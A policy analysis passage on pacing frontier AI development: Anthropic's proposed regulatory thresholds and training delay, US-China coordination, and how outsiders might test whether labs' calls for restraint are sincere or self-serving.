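President Trump has refused to slow AI development down, so neither is likely soon. His adviser David Sacks has argued that Anthropic's regulatory proposals could catch smaller developers because they apply to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. But Anthropic's June framework covers a company only if it also has AI revenue above $500 million a year or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. In *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026) expects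 the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and reports growing calls for new restrictions. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, which would let some of them act first.

Beijing has also rejected the calls to slow down. The American proposals give it little reason to agree, since Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to deny it advanced chips. Slowing down on those terms could keep China behind. Amodei does praise the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and the two governments might build on that without settling the dispute over chips.

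AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that American rules slowing domestic AI development would also slow Chinese developers, even without their government's consent, partly because they would have weaker American models to draw on. If so, America would lose less of its lead than the length of the delay suggests. The effect would be smaller if Chinese companies relied more on their own methods.

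### Caution or advantage

Sceptics think the leading companies are protecting their position in a way that makes them look good. Karpf, for example, distrusts self-regulation led by Anthropic. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Giansiracusa did not believe the company was sincere about slowing down and thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed.

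The companies reply that they lose something by slowing down. OpenAI points to its September pause, and Amodei to revenue and leads that Anthropic has given up. He writes that the company has argued for regulation even when this led to accusations of hype and attempted regulatory capture. Both sides can cite his remark that coordinated pacing would preserve developers' commercial advantage, since a careful company would want such an arrangement so it could be more cautious, and a self-interested one to keep its lead.

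The proposals support the sceptics less than one might expect. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would favour rules that were expensive for newcomers and easy for itself. The waiting period does nearly the opposite, because it applies to models significantly more capable than existing ones, and Anthropic builds some of those. The spending and revenue thresholds spare small competitors. But Amodei's programme also includes audits, risk assessments and licensed testing, which a rich company can afford more easily than one that has only just crossed the thresholds.

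A lab's actions when restraint threatens its rank would be better evidence than its proposals. If a rival passes Anthropic while the training run is on hold, and Anthropic still waits until its security work is done, sceptics will struggle to explain it. They will have a strong case if Anthropic instead resumes early and cites the competition. The company could make this easier to judge by publishing its conditions for resuming before January.

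Outsiders should also check whether the lab makes up the lost time. A lab can start a run six weeks late, then use more chips and finish on the original date. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was responsible for much of the increase. If that pace continues through the delay, Anthropic will have changed its schedule without slowing the frontier much. A measurable fall in the pace would be harder to fake than a delay, especially if evaluators confirmed it.

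The length of the voluntary wait is another test. Anthropic could move from 14 days towards the 60 it recommends as it learns what it loses by waiting. A self-interested company would stay at 14 until the law required more, but a careful one might do the same if it sincerely feared losing its influence. An unchanged wait therefore would not show which kind of company Anthropic is, though a longer one would count in its favour.

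OpenAI would provide the most useful evidence by proposing a first threshold that its own next model might fail to meet. A threshold far above anything it plans to build would not constrain it. It could also name the rivals whose agreement would trigger a pause and let an evaluator confirm that its own training had stopped. If Anthropic then refused a pause on those terms, or OpenAI found a reason to withdraw them after Anthropic accepted, outsiders would learn more about the motives of the company that refused or withdrew than they could from another essay.
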